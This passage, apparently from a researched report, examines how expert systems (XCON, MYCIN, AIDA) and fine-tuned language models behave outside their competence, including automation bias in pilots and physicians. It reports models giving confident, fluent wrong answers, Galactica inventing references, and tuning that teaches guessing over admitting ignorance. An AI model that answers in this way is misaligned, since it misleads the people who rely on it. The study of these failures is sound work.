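| May–December 1980 | Problem reports on about 40% of orders | Orders on which factory staff suspected a fault, rightly or wrongly | McDermott |
| About 1986 | Over 97% of VAX-11 orders | Orders that XCON configured | Bobrow and colleagues |

The last figure, 97%, measures coverage, so it would be the same even if many of those configurations were wrong. Bobrow and colleagues add that XCON's configurations were more accurate than earlier ones, but they give no error rate.

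The problems behind the 40% fell fairly evenly into five classes: a wrong component description, a wrong rule, a missing rule, a mistake in the typed-in data, and a misunderstanding by the person who made the report. If each report concerned one problem, each class affected about 8% of orders. The first three classes were faults in XCON's own rules and database, and together they affected about 24% of orders. This rough estimate leaves out any error that nobody noticed, but it is still far above the 3% of a few months earlier. Many people at Digital were disappointed, because they had expected XCON to get at least 90% of orders right soon after the test.

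The difference is probably due in part to the orders, which had grown more complex by June 1980, and to the new report form, which made complaining easier. McDermott's own explanation was that XCON had so far processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. His sample runs support this, since about a third of the rules fired on all 20 orders and another third fired on none. A test of 50 orders uses the common rules many times but may never use the rare ones. If one order in 100 needs a particular exception, the chance that none of 50 orders needs it is 0.99^50, or about 60%.

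### A catalogue as a boundary check

XCON received almost no out-of-scope queries, an advantage no medical program could have. Digital's customers could order only what Digital sold, and Digital knew its own product line. A topic filter would therefore have had almost nothing to remove.

The catalogue also made one kind of unfamiliar case, an unlisted part, easy to detect. A program that can't find a part number in its database can stop or call for help before any rule fires. MYCIN's "unrecognized response" relied on the same principle, but a list of parts describes a computer much more completely than a set of standard findings describes a patient. If a part's description was missing, Digital's engineers could in principle supply it.

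The component descriptions were hard to collect. In May 1979 the database covered fewer than 100 of the 420 components. Completing it took about three person-months because no single source at Digital held all the information and much of it was not machine-readable. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, a history with no named author that draws on Bachant and McDermott's "R1 Revisited" (1984), reports that missing descriptions remained a problem even after rule errors had become rare.

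A wrong database entry is harder to notice than a missing one because it passes the check. Wrong descriptions caused about a fifth of the problems in 1980. If the database understates how much power a board draws, for instance, a configuration can satisfy every rule about power limits and still overload the real machine's power supply.

Unforeseen combinations of known parts also pass the check. About 180 of the 420 components were bundles of the other 240. Those 240 basic parts form 28,680 pairs and almost 2.3 million sets of three, and an average order had 88 components. Most combinations need no special treatment, but nobody could go through them all to find the ones that do. Looking up each part confirms that Digital sells it, but doesn't show whether anyone has written rules for using the parts together.

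New machines could cause both kinds of trouble. In October 1980 two of Digital's staff extended XCON to the VAX-11/750. Configuring it required much of the same knowledge as configuring the 780, but several important constraints were different. If they had added only the new machine's parts to the database, every look-up would have succeeded, but XCON would have applied the 780's rules to a 750.

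Configuring a computer also depended on facts about the customer's room. Early versions of XCON had no such information, so the program assumed an indefinitely long room, placed the equipment in a straight line, and chose cables to suit. McDermott acknowledged that some of the cable lengths would be unreliable, since they depended on how the customer actually arranged the equipment. The program could not have detected a pillar or a busy doorway from an order. His group fixed this late in 1980 by letting users describe the room.

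XCON could also produce a correct configuration that the factory couldn't use. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that the program added the missing parts to every incomplete order, although its builders had designed it to do that. The factory normally assembled what it could from the parts ordered and asked the customer about the rest, so it could not build from a plan that included parts nobody had bought. The solution was to configure such orders twice, the second time without the components whose prerequisites were missing.

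### Rules that went out of date

Digital kept changing its products, so XCON's rules had to change too. MYCIN's builders, by contrast, could finish a set of rules for meningitis and expect most of them to hold for some years.

| Date | Rules (approximate) | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Exceptions added, full set of components |
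| June 1980 | 500 | Program rewritten, redundant rules removed |
| December 1980 | 850 | New capabilities and corrections |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | All Digital systems that sold in volume |
| 1987 | 6,200 | After seven years of use |

The figures up to 1980 are McDermott's, and the one for 1983 comes from KubeDojo. The last is from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987), which also reports that about half of the rules changed every year. With 6,200 rules, that is about 3,100 a year, or 60 a week. Some of these changes may have been tidying up rather than responses to new products, but a copy of XCON that Digital had stopped maintaining would still have gone out of date quickly.

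This way of leaving a domain differs from those in the medical cases. The program and its permitted scope (configure whatever Digital sells) stay the same, but the program becomes less competent as Digital's products change. A rule that was correct in January can be wrong by December, and it will fire just as readily. Test results from the previous year are weak evidence of how well such a program works now, unless somebody has kept its knowledge up to date.

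Digital was expanding XCON's domain while still fixing problems inside it. Of the 350 or so rules that XCON gained in the second half of 1980, only about 100 supplied knowledge that problem reports had shown to be missing. The other 250 let it do new things, such as planning the floor layout. Bobrow and colleagues give a similar breakdown of 2,500 later additions. Slightly less than half refined what XCON already did, about 35% covered new types of computer, and about 15% widened the task itself.

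The work needed a permanent staff. Digital planned a group of 12 for the first year: a manager, three people to collect component data, five to maintain the rules, and three to make the program easier for other departments to use. Rule-writers took about three months to become proficient in XCON's programming language. By the mid-1980s the project had taken more than 50 person-years, compared with less than one for the version that passed the 1979 test. Each addition also made the next one harder. Rules added one at a time overlapped and repeated each other, so the 1980 rewrite could remove a third of them while adding some capabilities. In 1987 XCON still performed satisfactorily, according to Soloway and colleagues, but it had become so hard to change that Digital was writing its successor in a new rule language.

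### How much of the success was due to narrowness?

A narrow scope clearly helped to get XCON started. McDermott and Digital nearly began with the PDP-11, an older family of computers with more than ten times as many components as the VAX and vaguer rules for combining them. McDermott thought that if they had, Digital would probably never have adopted the program. The VAX domain was small enough for one person to encode most of the basic knowledge in a few months, and for six experts to check 50 orders.

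But a narrow scope did not guarantee success. Digital had tried to solve the same problem three times before and failed. Bobrow and colleagues attribute this partly to conventional programs, which made it hard to see how pieces of knowledge interacted and to add new ones. XCON's scope in regular use was narrowest during most of 1980, when it handled a single model and factory staff reported problems on 40% of orders. It later handled the whole PDP-11 family, and Digital was still satisfied with it. If a narrow scope had kept errors down, we would expect roughly the opposite pattern.

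The people around the program account for much of the difference. In 1980 the technical editor who had previously configured VAX-11/780 systems became XCON's "supervisor" and checked its diagrams before passing the correct ones to the technicians. If the program makes an error on a share e of orders and the reviewer catches a share c of those, then e(1 − c) of orders reach the factory floor with an error. With the rough estimate of 24% for e and an invented 90% for c, that is 2.4%. Without a reviewer, the program would have had to cut its error rate tenfold to match that. The experts in the 1979 test thought XCON likely to do better than human configurers partly because people's attention lapses, and a reviewer checking diagrams all day can miss errors for the same reason. But the technicians still had to build the machine and make it work, which gave them another chance to find the fault.

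Review worked because XCON's output could be checked. There is a definite answer to whether a board fits a slot or a power supply can carry a load, whereas the specialists who judged MYCIN's prescriptions often disagreed about the right treatment. Digital also had time to look for mistakes, since an order could wait six to nine months before assembly, and a financial reason to do so, since customers paid only once their machines were running.

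When the maintenance group fixed a faulty rule, every later order that needed the rule benefited, whereas a reviewer who caught an error corrected only one order. The group depended on the reviewers because most gaps in the rules were found only when someone saw a wrong diagram. XCON could not report these gaps itself, because it could not distinguish orders that its rules properly covered from orders that merely met the rules' conditions.

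A system from the same period shows that designers could plan for such gaps. Xerox's Pride, which Bobrow and colleagues also describe, helped engineers design the paper paths inside copiers. Its builders assumed that some design knowledge would always be missing, so they made it an assistant to the engineer. When a design broke a constraint and Pride's stored advice did not lead to an acceptable fix, it prompted the engineer for guidance. This let Pride fail gracefully, but only when someone had already written down the constraint that the design broke.

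Digital had a narrow task, checkable output, a reviewer and a maintenance staff all at once, so XCON's history doesn't show how much each contributed. It does suggest what a company would lose by copying only the narrow task. The company's system would be much like the XCON of 1980 without its supervisor. The system's mistakes would reach technicians as finished diagrams, and its rules would become more outdated with every new product.

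## How people worked with expert systems outside their competence

McCarthy accepted MYCIN on the condition that its user understood the program's limits, and Digital had a technical editor check XCON's diagrams. Both arrangements relied on a person to notice when an answer didn't fit the case. In the late 1980s, researchers studying how people work with machines began to test whether users could do this.

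### Technicians who followed instructions

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who used an expert system to find faults in an electromechanical device. The program chose each test, and the technician carried it out and typed in the result. This worked well when the repair went as the program's builders had expected, but real repairs often did not. An instruction could be ambiguous, a technician could make a mistake, or the program could pursue the wrong fault. Technicians who formed their own idea of the fault and used it to judge the program's line of investigation handled these problems better than those who only gathered data for the program.

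For example, a technician might leave a switch in the wrong position before measuring a voltage. The low reading would match the rules for a failed power supply, so the program would call for a new one. It would have no way to detect the mistake. A technician who has been thinking about the fault may find the reading odd and check the setup, but one who is waiting for the next instruction has little reason to.

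However, active technicians may simply be more capable, so this contrast can't show how much the division of labour contributed. Researchers have to give comparable people different versions of the same program to measure that.

### Thirty pilots and a storm forecast

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, ran such an experiment with 30 commercial airline pilots, who had flown an average of 9,300 hours for airlines. Each pilot had to decide what an aircraft already in the air should do about bad weather ahead. The software displayed a map with the current weather and a one-hour forecast, and worked out the fuel and flying time for any route. Layton and colleagues assigned ten pilots at random to each of three versions:

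- **Sketching only.** The pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another.
- **Suggestions on request.** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic suggestions.** The pilot had both of these tools, but the computer also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case opened.

The software searched for good routes rather than applying an expert's rules, but it was brittle in the same way, because it treated the forecast as certain. Layton and colleagues chose the third of their four cases to exploit this weakness. The flight was from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered over a wide area. The software's automatic suggestion was an eastern route between two severe storms, which could easily grow and merge. A western route was safer, although it passed through some turbulence.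 All the pilots could see the same weather data and draw the western route.

| Pilots out of ten who ... | Sketching only | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: flew the computer's route (reasonable) | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 1: worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: chose the faster side of the storm | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 3: flew the computer's eastern route (poor) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
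| Case 3: worked out more than one general direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4: flew north of the storm, as the computer suggested (reasonable) | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Four pilots accepted the poor route when the computer volunteered it, and one pilot chose it without any suggestion. In their NASA report on the experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe this as "four times as many pilots". The ratio is accurate, but the groups were small. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this wide would turn up about 30% of the time if the two designs made no difference. The third case is best read as a demonstration that the problem can happen to experienced pilots, with only a rough idea of how often.

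The first case gives much firmer evidence that suggestions change people's choices. Nine pilots in each group with computer suggestions flew the computer's route, compared with only two of the sketchers. Six sketchers stayed farther from the storm. Every route in that case was reasonable, so following the computer did no harm, but pilots who had its help considered fewer alternatives.

Layton and colleagues found no relationship between the pilots' performance and the amount or type of flying they had done. The researchers had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty in the forecast, but did not realise that this would affect the first case until they saw the results.

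The suggestions also did some good. In the second case, the faster route was north of the storm, with a tailwind. Four sketchers went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the sketchers had never opened the wind display. One sketcher in the third case flew so far around the weather that the flight used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route. If a company removed the computer's suggestions to avoid the error in the third case, it would have to accept more mistakes like these.

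### Why the order of work matters

In the third case, nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions worked out a route in at least one other direction, more than in either of the other groups, but four of them still took the bad route. These data support Layton and colleagues, who rejected as too shallow the obvious explanation that the pilots trusted the computer too much and stopped thinking.

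The pilots' spoken comments during the first case suggest what went wrong. Pilots who sketched their own route had to build it one leg at a time, and at one navigation point they had to choose between turning towards the destination and continuing past the storm. To choose, they zoomed in, saw how close one path came to the forecast storm, and began to wonder what would happen if the forecast were wrong. Pilots who received a complete route mostly looked at it on the national map, where it seemed to clear the weather, then checked the time and fuel and accepted it. They had the same information available, but their task didn't require them to look closely at the part of the map that had raised doubts for the sketchers.

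In the third case, the suggestion also became the default. Several pilots in the automatic group drew a western route, saw moderate turbulence on its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They saw no other option, so they returned to the suggested eastern route without testing it in a similar way. One later said he preferred the western route.

Seeing a recommendation can therefore make reviewers less likely to catch a bad one. The XCON calculation in the previous section treated the reviewer's catch rate, c, as fixed. In the third case, nine out of ten pilots avoided the bad route when they planned for themselves, but only six out of ten did when the computer displayed it first. If those proportions held more widely, c would fall from 90% to 60% and four times as many bad plans would get through, even with equally skilled reviewers.

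People who examine a problem before seeing the program's answer may notice facts the program leaves out, such as an unreliable forecast, and can compare the answer with their own view. If they see the answer first, it directs their attention to the facts the program considered, which tend to support it. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) extended the work to 27 airline dispatchers as well as 30 pilots. It concluded that a suggestion early in someone's own evaluation can affect how that person assesses the situation, as well as which solution they prefer. *Weasel*, a paper by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder on a military planning tool, noted that the harm in the flight study appeared smaller when people explored the problem before seeing the computer's solution.

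But people may not explore much even when they can. The pilots who had to ask for a suggestion could first study the weather for as long as they liked. In the third case, only three of them worked out more than one general direction, and three flew the poor route, almost as many as in the automatic group. Working alone doesn't guarantee exploration either. The sketcher who chose the eastern route picked whichever next point looked farther from a storm and never compared the whole route with a western one. He, too, said afterwards that the western route was clearly better.

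Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer should offer the best route on each side of a storm and leave the pilot to choose, because having to choose would make the pilot look at the data. They also warned that pilots might fixate on these routes and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them were poor. Hayes and colleagues list this idea among the remedies that the flight researchers had proposed but not tested, along with another in which the human proposes a solution and the computer criticises it.

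### A blood-bank program that criticised instead of answering

Researchers were able to try criticism in hospital blood banks. Some patients carry antibodies that attack certain donors' red cells, so before a transfusion a medical technologist has to find out which antibodies a patient has. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with several samples of red cells and records which ones react. Each sample carries a known set of antigens, the molecules that antibodies bind to. If a sample carries a particular antigen and doesn't react, the technologist can usually rule out the matching antibody. This process of elimination is long, and it is easy to rule out an antibody too soon.

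*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) describes an expert system for this task. The technologist marked antibodies as ruled out or likely, and AIDA checked those marks against its knowledge base. It flagged any step that looked wrong and gave the reason. A technologist who made no detectable mistakes would rarely be interrupted. Unlike users of the automatic version of the flight planner, technologists had always started their own reasoning before the program commented on it.

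Guerlain and colleagues compared technologists who used AIDA with a group who had no decision support. Over four test cases, the AIDA group had a much lower rate of misdiagnosis (p < 0.000005). On the one case that fell outside AIDA's competence, the AIDA group did better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This result is still encouraging for a program outside its competence, because the flight planner's users, if anything, did worse in that situation. A critiquing program that lacks the relevant knowledge will often raise no objection, and the technologist then works much as before. It can do harm by objecting to a correct step, but the technologist has a reason for that step and can weigh it against the program's. However, the comparison was with no program at all, so it shows that criticism helps but not that it is safer than recommendation. Testing that would require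 varying the program's role while keeping the task the same. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, a 1996 study from the same field, examined alternative designs.

Some simple arithmetic shows when the choice of design would matter. Suppose that people working alone decide badly in 10% of cases, and that either kind of program cuts this to 2% where the program is competent. Outside its competence, suppose that a recommending program raises the figure to 40%, as in the third flight case, while a critic leaves it at 10%. These are illustrative figures, not estimates. If b is the share of cases outside the program's competence, the share of bad decisions is:

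recommendation: 0.02(1 − b) + 0.40b

criticism: 0.02(1 − b) + 0.10b

With b at 5%, people make bad decisions in 3.9% of cases with the recommending program and 2.4% with the critic. Both rates are far better than the 10% without a program, so a hospital or airline would be right to use either. But about half of the bad decisions made with the recommending program come from the 5% of cases outside its competence. Once b passes about 21%, people would do better without its recommendations. With these figures, the critic is never worse than no program, whatever the value of b. INTERNIST-1 lacked a major diagnosis in more than half of the hospital cases its builders considered, so b could quite possibly exceed 21%.

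Criticism saves little labour, though, because the user still does the whole task, and it only works if the user is able to do it. A technologist can propose an antibody for AIDA to check, but someone who asks a chatbot about tax because they know nothing about it has no answer to offer for criticism.

### Physicians and wrong advice from ChatGPT

A trial in Pakistan tested whether physicians catch wrong advice from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The physicians first took a course in AI, which was to cover how to evaluate a model's output, according to the trial's registration (Akhtar, 2025, *Trust or Verify?*). The course lasted 20 hours, and 44 physicians then worked through six fictitious cases, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians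 Wrong*. They could consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and about 70% did. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either advice without errors or advice into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes.

Physicians who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, gives average scores of 73.3% with flawed advice and 84.9% with correct advice. It reports the gap as 14 percentage points, although the averages differ by 11.6. The larger figure may be statistically adjusted. The group given flawed advice also scored 18.3 points lower on naming the right diagnosis as the most likely one.

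Only three of the six cases contained mistakes. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 23 points, twice the difference in their averages across all six. Some physicians never opened the advice, so the average effect is smaller than the effect on those who read it.

Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the newsletter is wrong to describe the gap as the effect of using AI. The trial compared bad advice with good advice. Some of the gap may be harm from the mistakes, and some may be help from the correct answers. A third group with no advice would have separated the two. The flight study had such a group, the sketchers, so its results can suggest that a bad recommendation is worse than none.

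The trial shows that a substantial gap between the groups remained despite two common safeguards, training and the freedom to ignore the advice. This fits the flight study, where pilots could reject the computer's route and had the tools to find a better one. It is less clear whether the order of work matters as much for language models, because the trial did not compare physicians who committed to a diagnosis before reading the advice with physicians who read the advice first. The researchers also planted the mistakes, so the result concerns how physicians handle wrong advice, not how often a model gives it. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but that wouldn't make the remaining ones easier to spot.

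A language model's errors outside its domain may be harder to spot than an expert system's. MYCIN could display the rules behind a conclusion, so in McCarthy's cholera example, an attentive physician could have noticed that none of the rules mentioned fluid loss. MYCIN's fixed vocabulary also gave some warning, whereas a language model accepts the case in the physician's own words and replies fluently, referring to its details. If the physician asks for an explanation, the model generates more prose, which can be just as plausible and may not reflect how it produced the answer. NEJM Clinician calls this a "fluency trap".

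This difference is easy to overstate, because a visible warning sign helps only people who look at it. The pilots, for example, had the weather on their screens throughout. No experiment described here gave some people wrong advice as a rule trace and others the same advice as prose, so the size of any difference is unknown.

Developers can try to add a warning when a model's wording gives no sign that its advice may be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and put serious errors into the advice for three of them. A control group saw only the advice. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical accuracy rating for the advice, averaged across three language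 models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored significantly higher than the control group.

The traffic light helps the physician detect the boundary by marking the cases that need a closer look. This was probably easier in the trial than it would be in a hospital, because the researchers had inserted errors into ChatGPT's advice by hand, and there was no reason for the three rating models to share them. When a patient has a disease that medical texts barely cover, all four models may lack the same knowledge. The rating models could then rate a wrong diagnosis highly, and the green light would give the physician one more reason to accept it.

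## Language models trained or tuned for a single domain

Users often fail to notice when a system is outside its competence, and a second model may fail to detect it too. The alternative is for the system to detect this itself, but a group of researchers argued in the 1980s that doing so would take far more general knowledge than any expert system had. If they were right, a narrow model is unlikely to fail gracefully.

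### The case for breadth

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quoted McCarthy's complaint about brittleness and described how people avoid it. When our expert knowledge doesn't apply, we fall back on more general knowledge, though reluctantly because it is weaker. Some of it is facts found in an encyclopedia, and some is common sense that its writers assume readers already have, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. We also draw analogies from unrelated fields. For example, a doctor who is stuck might think of the disease as an invading army and try to contain it.

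In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) pictured an expert system on a high plateau of competence with a sheer drop at the edge. People have a wider plateau with a gentler slope at its edge, because they can fall back on layers of weaker, more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar circuit can try general electronics, then the data for each component, then switching the circuit off and on. Lenat and Feigenbaum called this idea the breadth hypothesis.

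Their best-known example is a skin-disease program that examines a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. General knowledge could help the program in two ways. Knowing about cars might lead it to suggest rust, which is a useful answer from outside dermatology. Knowing that cars don't catch diseases might lead it to recognise that the case is outside its field. A program could know enough to suggest rust and still not recognise that it had reached the limit of its field.

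Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that they had less hard evidence for the breadth hypothesis than for the value of specialist knowledge. Cyc, which Lenat had started in 1984, was supposed to supply the missing breadth through common-sense knowledge that its staff wrote down by hand. The 1985 paper set out a ten-year schedule for the work. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was only then reaching the market. In one application, it flagged possible insider dealing because two people had once sat next to each other and so presumably knew each other.

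In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu estimates that it produced 30 million rules and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and judges that it failed. Work on Cyc continues, however, according to *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025). Liu also complains that the secrecy of Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, made the project harder to judge, and that there is still no evidence of general intelligence. Cyc therefore provides little evidence about whether breadth makes failure graceful. Lenat came to think that Cyc and language models needed each other, and in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) proposed combining them.

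Language models have meanwhile acquired breadth by training on enormous amounts of text. Researchers can now test the hypothesis in two ways, by training a model on a single domain from the start or by tuning a broad model for one.

### Mini-Enedina: 60,000 beam problems and nothing else

*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) presents Mini-Enedina, a model trained from scratch to analyse power transmission shafts using Timoshenko beam theory, which describes how beams bend and takes shear into account. It has 37.5 million parameters (adjustable weights), while general models usually have billions. The researchers trained it on 60,000 synthetic problems in Portuguese. A conventional solver produced the solutions, and the researchers kept only those that passed several checks. The model's answers contain reasoning, Python code for the calculation,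 and a report on whether the solution passed its checks.

Leitão Filho and colleagues tested it on 6,000 problems that they had held back:

| Level | Perplexity | Valid structure | Numerical grounding | Stopped in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor (deflection) | 1.08 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Master (stress) | 1.08 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Doctor (fatigue) | 1.09 | 100% | 100% | 85% |

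Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. A score of 1.08 means Mini-Enedina typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 93%. But much of each answer is standard code and formatting, which is easy to predict, as the paper acknowledges. If, for illustration, 95% of the tokens were boilerplate that the model predicted perfectly, its perplexity on the other 5%, which would include the numbers an engineer cares about, would be between 4 and 5. Automated checks produced the perfect scores for structure and numerical grounding, and no engineer reviewed the answers. The test problems came from the same generator as the training problems.

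The researchers then asked Mini-Enedina about historical events, literary interpretation and general physics, and it produced repetitive, incoherent text. They give no figures for this, but they argue that a user would see at once the output was useless. They call the failure detectable, but concede that it is not graceful in the strict sense because the model doesn't explicitly refuse.

This is a fair description. Nobody will act on gibberish, so it isn't a confident error, and for distant questions Mini-Enedina's ignorance has much the same practical effect as a refusal. However, the paper's safety argument assumes that the model explicitly refuses every question outside its domain. The paper calculates a model's expected harm by multiplying each domain's share of the questions by the error rate and the harm per error there, then adding up the results. Because of the refusal assumption,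 it drops every domain except the model's own.

A question just outside the domain would be a much harder test. Leitão Filho and colleagues state that Mini-Enedina can't analyse plates, shells or nonlinear materials, but their out-of-domain test covered only distant topics. A question about a plate would share many words with one about a shaft, such as "load", "thickness", "steel" and "deflection". Every training example with such words led to a complete beam analysis, so the model might well produce one for the plate too, with tidy code and plausible numbers, which would be a confident error like MYCIN's.

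The report on checks at the end of each answer could make this worse. Mini-Enedina generates the report itself, and its training data contained no reports of failed checks because every solution had passed. It would probably write a favourable report for a wrong answer. The code is a better safeguard, since an engineer can run it and compare the results, but running it would not reveal that it solves a beam problem when the question was about a plate.

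The study also doesn't compare its model with a general model of similar size fine-tuned on the same 60,000 problems, which is the comparison a buyer would most want. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the in-domain performance comes from excluding everything else and how much comes from good training data. The researchers name this comparison as a priority for future work. A small domain-only model can also serve as a filter that judges whether a text belongs to its domain, which a later section covers.

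A model can avoid writing gibberish even if its training domain is not much like ordinary life. Meta trained Galactica, which it released in November 2022, on scientific papers, textbooks, encyclopedias and other reference material. This training data was restricted but contained plenty of explanatory prose, and Galactica wrote fluently. Scientists soon showed that it also produced authoritative-looking articles with false statements and invented references, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days. Most of the damaging examples came from questions about science, which were within the scope Meta had intended.

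### Why a tuned general model stays fluent

Most specialist language models start as general ones, so they can write a fluent answer on almost anything. Part of the reason they do so is the way a language model picks words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities always add up to 1. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If all three scores fall by 5, the probabilities don't change, because only the gaps between the candidates matter, as with INTERNIST-1's diagnoses. An unfamiliar question may make the scores more even, which is a useful sign of doubt, but the software still picks a token and the reader sees only the word. The model can express ignorance only by generating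 words such as "I don't know", which it will do only if training has made them more probable than a guess.

Mini-Enedina picks tokens the same way. Its output on topics far from its domain is incoherent because it never learned how people write about them. A medical model built on a general model learned this before it specialised.

Fine-tuning seems to change how a model responds more than it removes knowledge. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) tested general models after further pretraining on one domain. The models appeared to have forgotten a great deal when questioned in a chat format, but much of this apparent loss arose because they had started to answer in code, which could hide the answer. Far less appeared to be missing when each question came after a few worked examples.

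Specialized models probably do lose some general ability. *Learn More, Forget Less* (2025) describes a sharp decline in general abilities as models gain expertise in fields such as medicine, finance and law. But a model that loses some knowledge of history and keeps all of its grammar will make more mistakes about history in sentences that read as well as before, which is not how Mini-Enedina fails.

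### What a model falls back on when it doesn't know

If tuning changes habits, the important habit is what the model does with a question it can't answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, traced this to a small part of the training data. A fine-tuning set usually includes some questions about things the model never learned in pretraining. The model struggles to learn the right answer to each of these, but it can still reduce its training error by learning what the answers to such questions tend to look like. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess". Formally, it is the single distribution of answers P that minimises

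Σ L(P, s_i)

where the sum covers the unfamiliar examples, s_i is the training target for each, and L is the penalty for missing it. P doesn't depend on the question. Their hypothesis was that a tuned model drifts towards this guess as questions become less familiar.

In one experiment, Llama 2 7B, a small general model, was tuned on multiple-choice questions. The training set was arranged so that the correct answer was B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half. The tuned model did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, whatever the correct answer was.

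In a second experiment, which used trivia questions, Kang and colleagues labelled the unfamiliar training examples "I don't know", and the model increasingly gave that reply to unfamiliar test questions. When they spread the same number of "I don't know" labels over familiar and unfamiliar examples alike, the resulting model gave that reply about as often to questions it could answer as to questions it couldn't. A developer who adds "I don't know" replies to a training set without checking what the model knows may therefore get a model that gives them whether or not it can answer.

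Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its answers, gave similar results. In one version, a correct answer scored 2 points, and a wrong answer or an abstention scored −3. A random guess among four options then averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points, which is better than −3, so the model learned to guess. In the other version, an abstention scored 0, so answering scored higher on average only if the chance of being right was above 60%, and the model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions.

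Many specialist training sets probably resemble the first version, pairing questions from the field with confident expert answers because developers want the model to answer that way. Some of those questions will be about things the base model never learned. According to Kang and colleagues, these examples teach the model to give an expert-sounding answer when it doesn't know the answer.

### Teaching new facts

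Developers often fine-tune a model to add facts it lacks, such as a hospital's protocols or a company's products. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues measured how this affects the model's existing knowledge. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times in varied ways, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

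The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and training on them had done little harm. With longer training, it learned them all and became worse at recalling other facts. In the most extreme case, where every training example was an unknown fact, the researchers tested the model on different questions that the original model had always answered correctly. It got 95.6% of these right at the early stopping point and 55.8% at the end. A model trained for just as long on well-known facts still scored 98.4%.

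Training a model on unknown facts about where places are could also lead to more wrong answers to other types of question, such as who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was learning to produce answers with no basis in its existing knowledge.

They also tried replacing the answers to the unknown facts with "I don't know". The table, calculated from their results, shows the outcomes for all the test questions when half of the training facts were unknown.

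| Label on unknown facts | Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answer | Stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Real answer | To the end | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | To the end | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, relabelling removed about 35 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 7 right ones. That is well worth it where errors do serious harm, but the model no longer learns the new facts, and teaching it those facts may have been the reason for fine-tuning.

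Gekhman and colleagues tested a single model, and both PaLM 2-S and Llama 2 are now several generations old. Later work points the same way. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) first checked that Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B could admit ignorance. They fine-tuned each model on three sets of new facts, two fictional and one from 2025 news, until it could recite them, then asked it questions it had no way to answer. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, human judges found no appropriate admissions of ignorance in any of the six combinations of model and fact set. With LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights, the rate of appropriate admissions was between 0% and 15%.

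One test question was whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025. The correct answer is Pope Francis, who died after Llama 3 was trained. The original model replied that it was not aware of any such announcement. After LoRA fine-tuning on fictional facts unrelated to the question, it answered Ringo Starr.

This loss is avoidable. Shen and colleagues' method freezes most of the weights, which limits how far training can shift the model. It also replaces the subject of each new fact with an invented one and penalises the tuned model for responding differently from the original. The model learns the fact about one person without learning to make up similar facts about others. It kept nearly perfect recall of the new facts and declined to answer 95% to 100% of the unanswerable questions. Its recall was about 99% on factual questions it could answer, so it was not declining everything.

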